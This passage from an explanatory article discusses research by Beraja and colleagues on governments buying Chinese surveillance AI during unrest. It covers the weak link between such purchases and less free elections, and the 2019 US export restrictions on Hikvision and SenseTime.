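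The evidence on how buyers used the technology is less clear. Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also tended to see their elections become less free. Only one of the 21 heaviest buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. These numbers are very small, and the technology may not have caused these outcomes. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that a move towards tighter control may explain both the purchases and the less free elections.

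They also can't tell exactly why such rulers prefer Chinese products. Price, subsidies or particular features could play a part. Another likely reason is that Chinese companies developed many of these products for police forces dealing with unrest in China. If so, a president who fears protests gets a product that another government has already used on its own people. The decision to buy is his, even if his country's voters dislike China for its treatment of dissidents.

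Mature democracies bought surveillance AI from China too, and accounted for nearly half of its deals. But in October 2019 the United States restricted exports of American technology to Hikvision, SenseTime and several other Chinese surveillance companies because of their role in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Rivalry probably made Washington more willing to act, since it was already in a trade war with China. Hikvision, which earns most of its money in China, still increased its revenue from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024.
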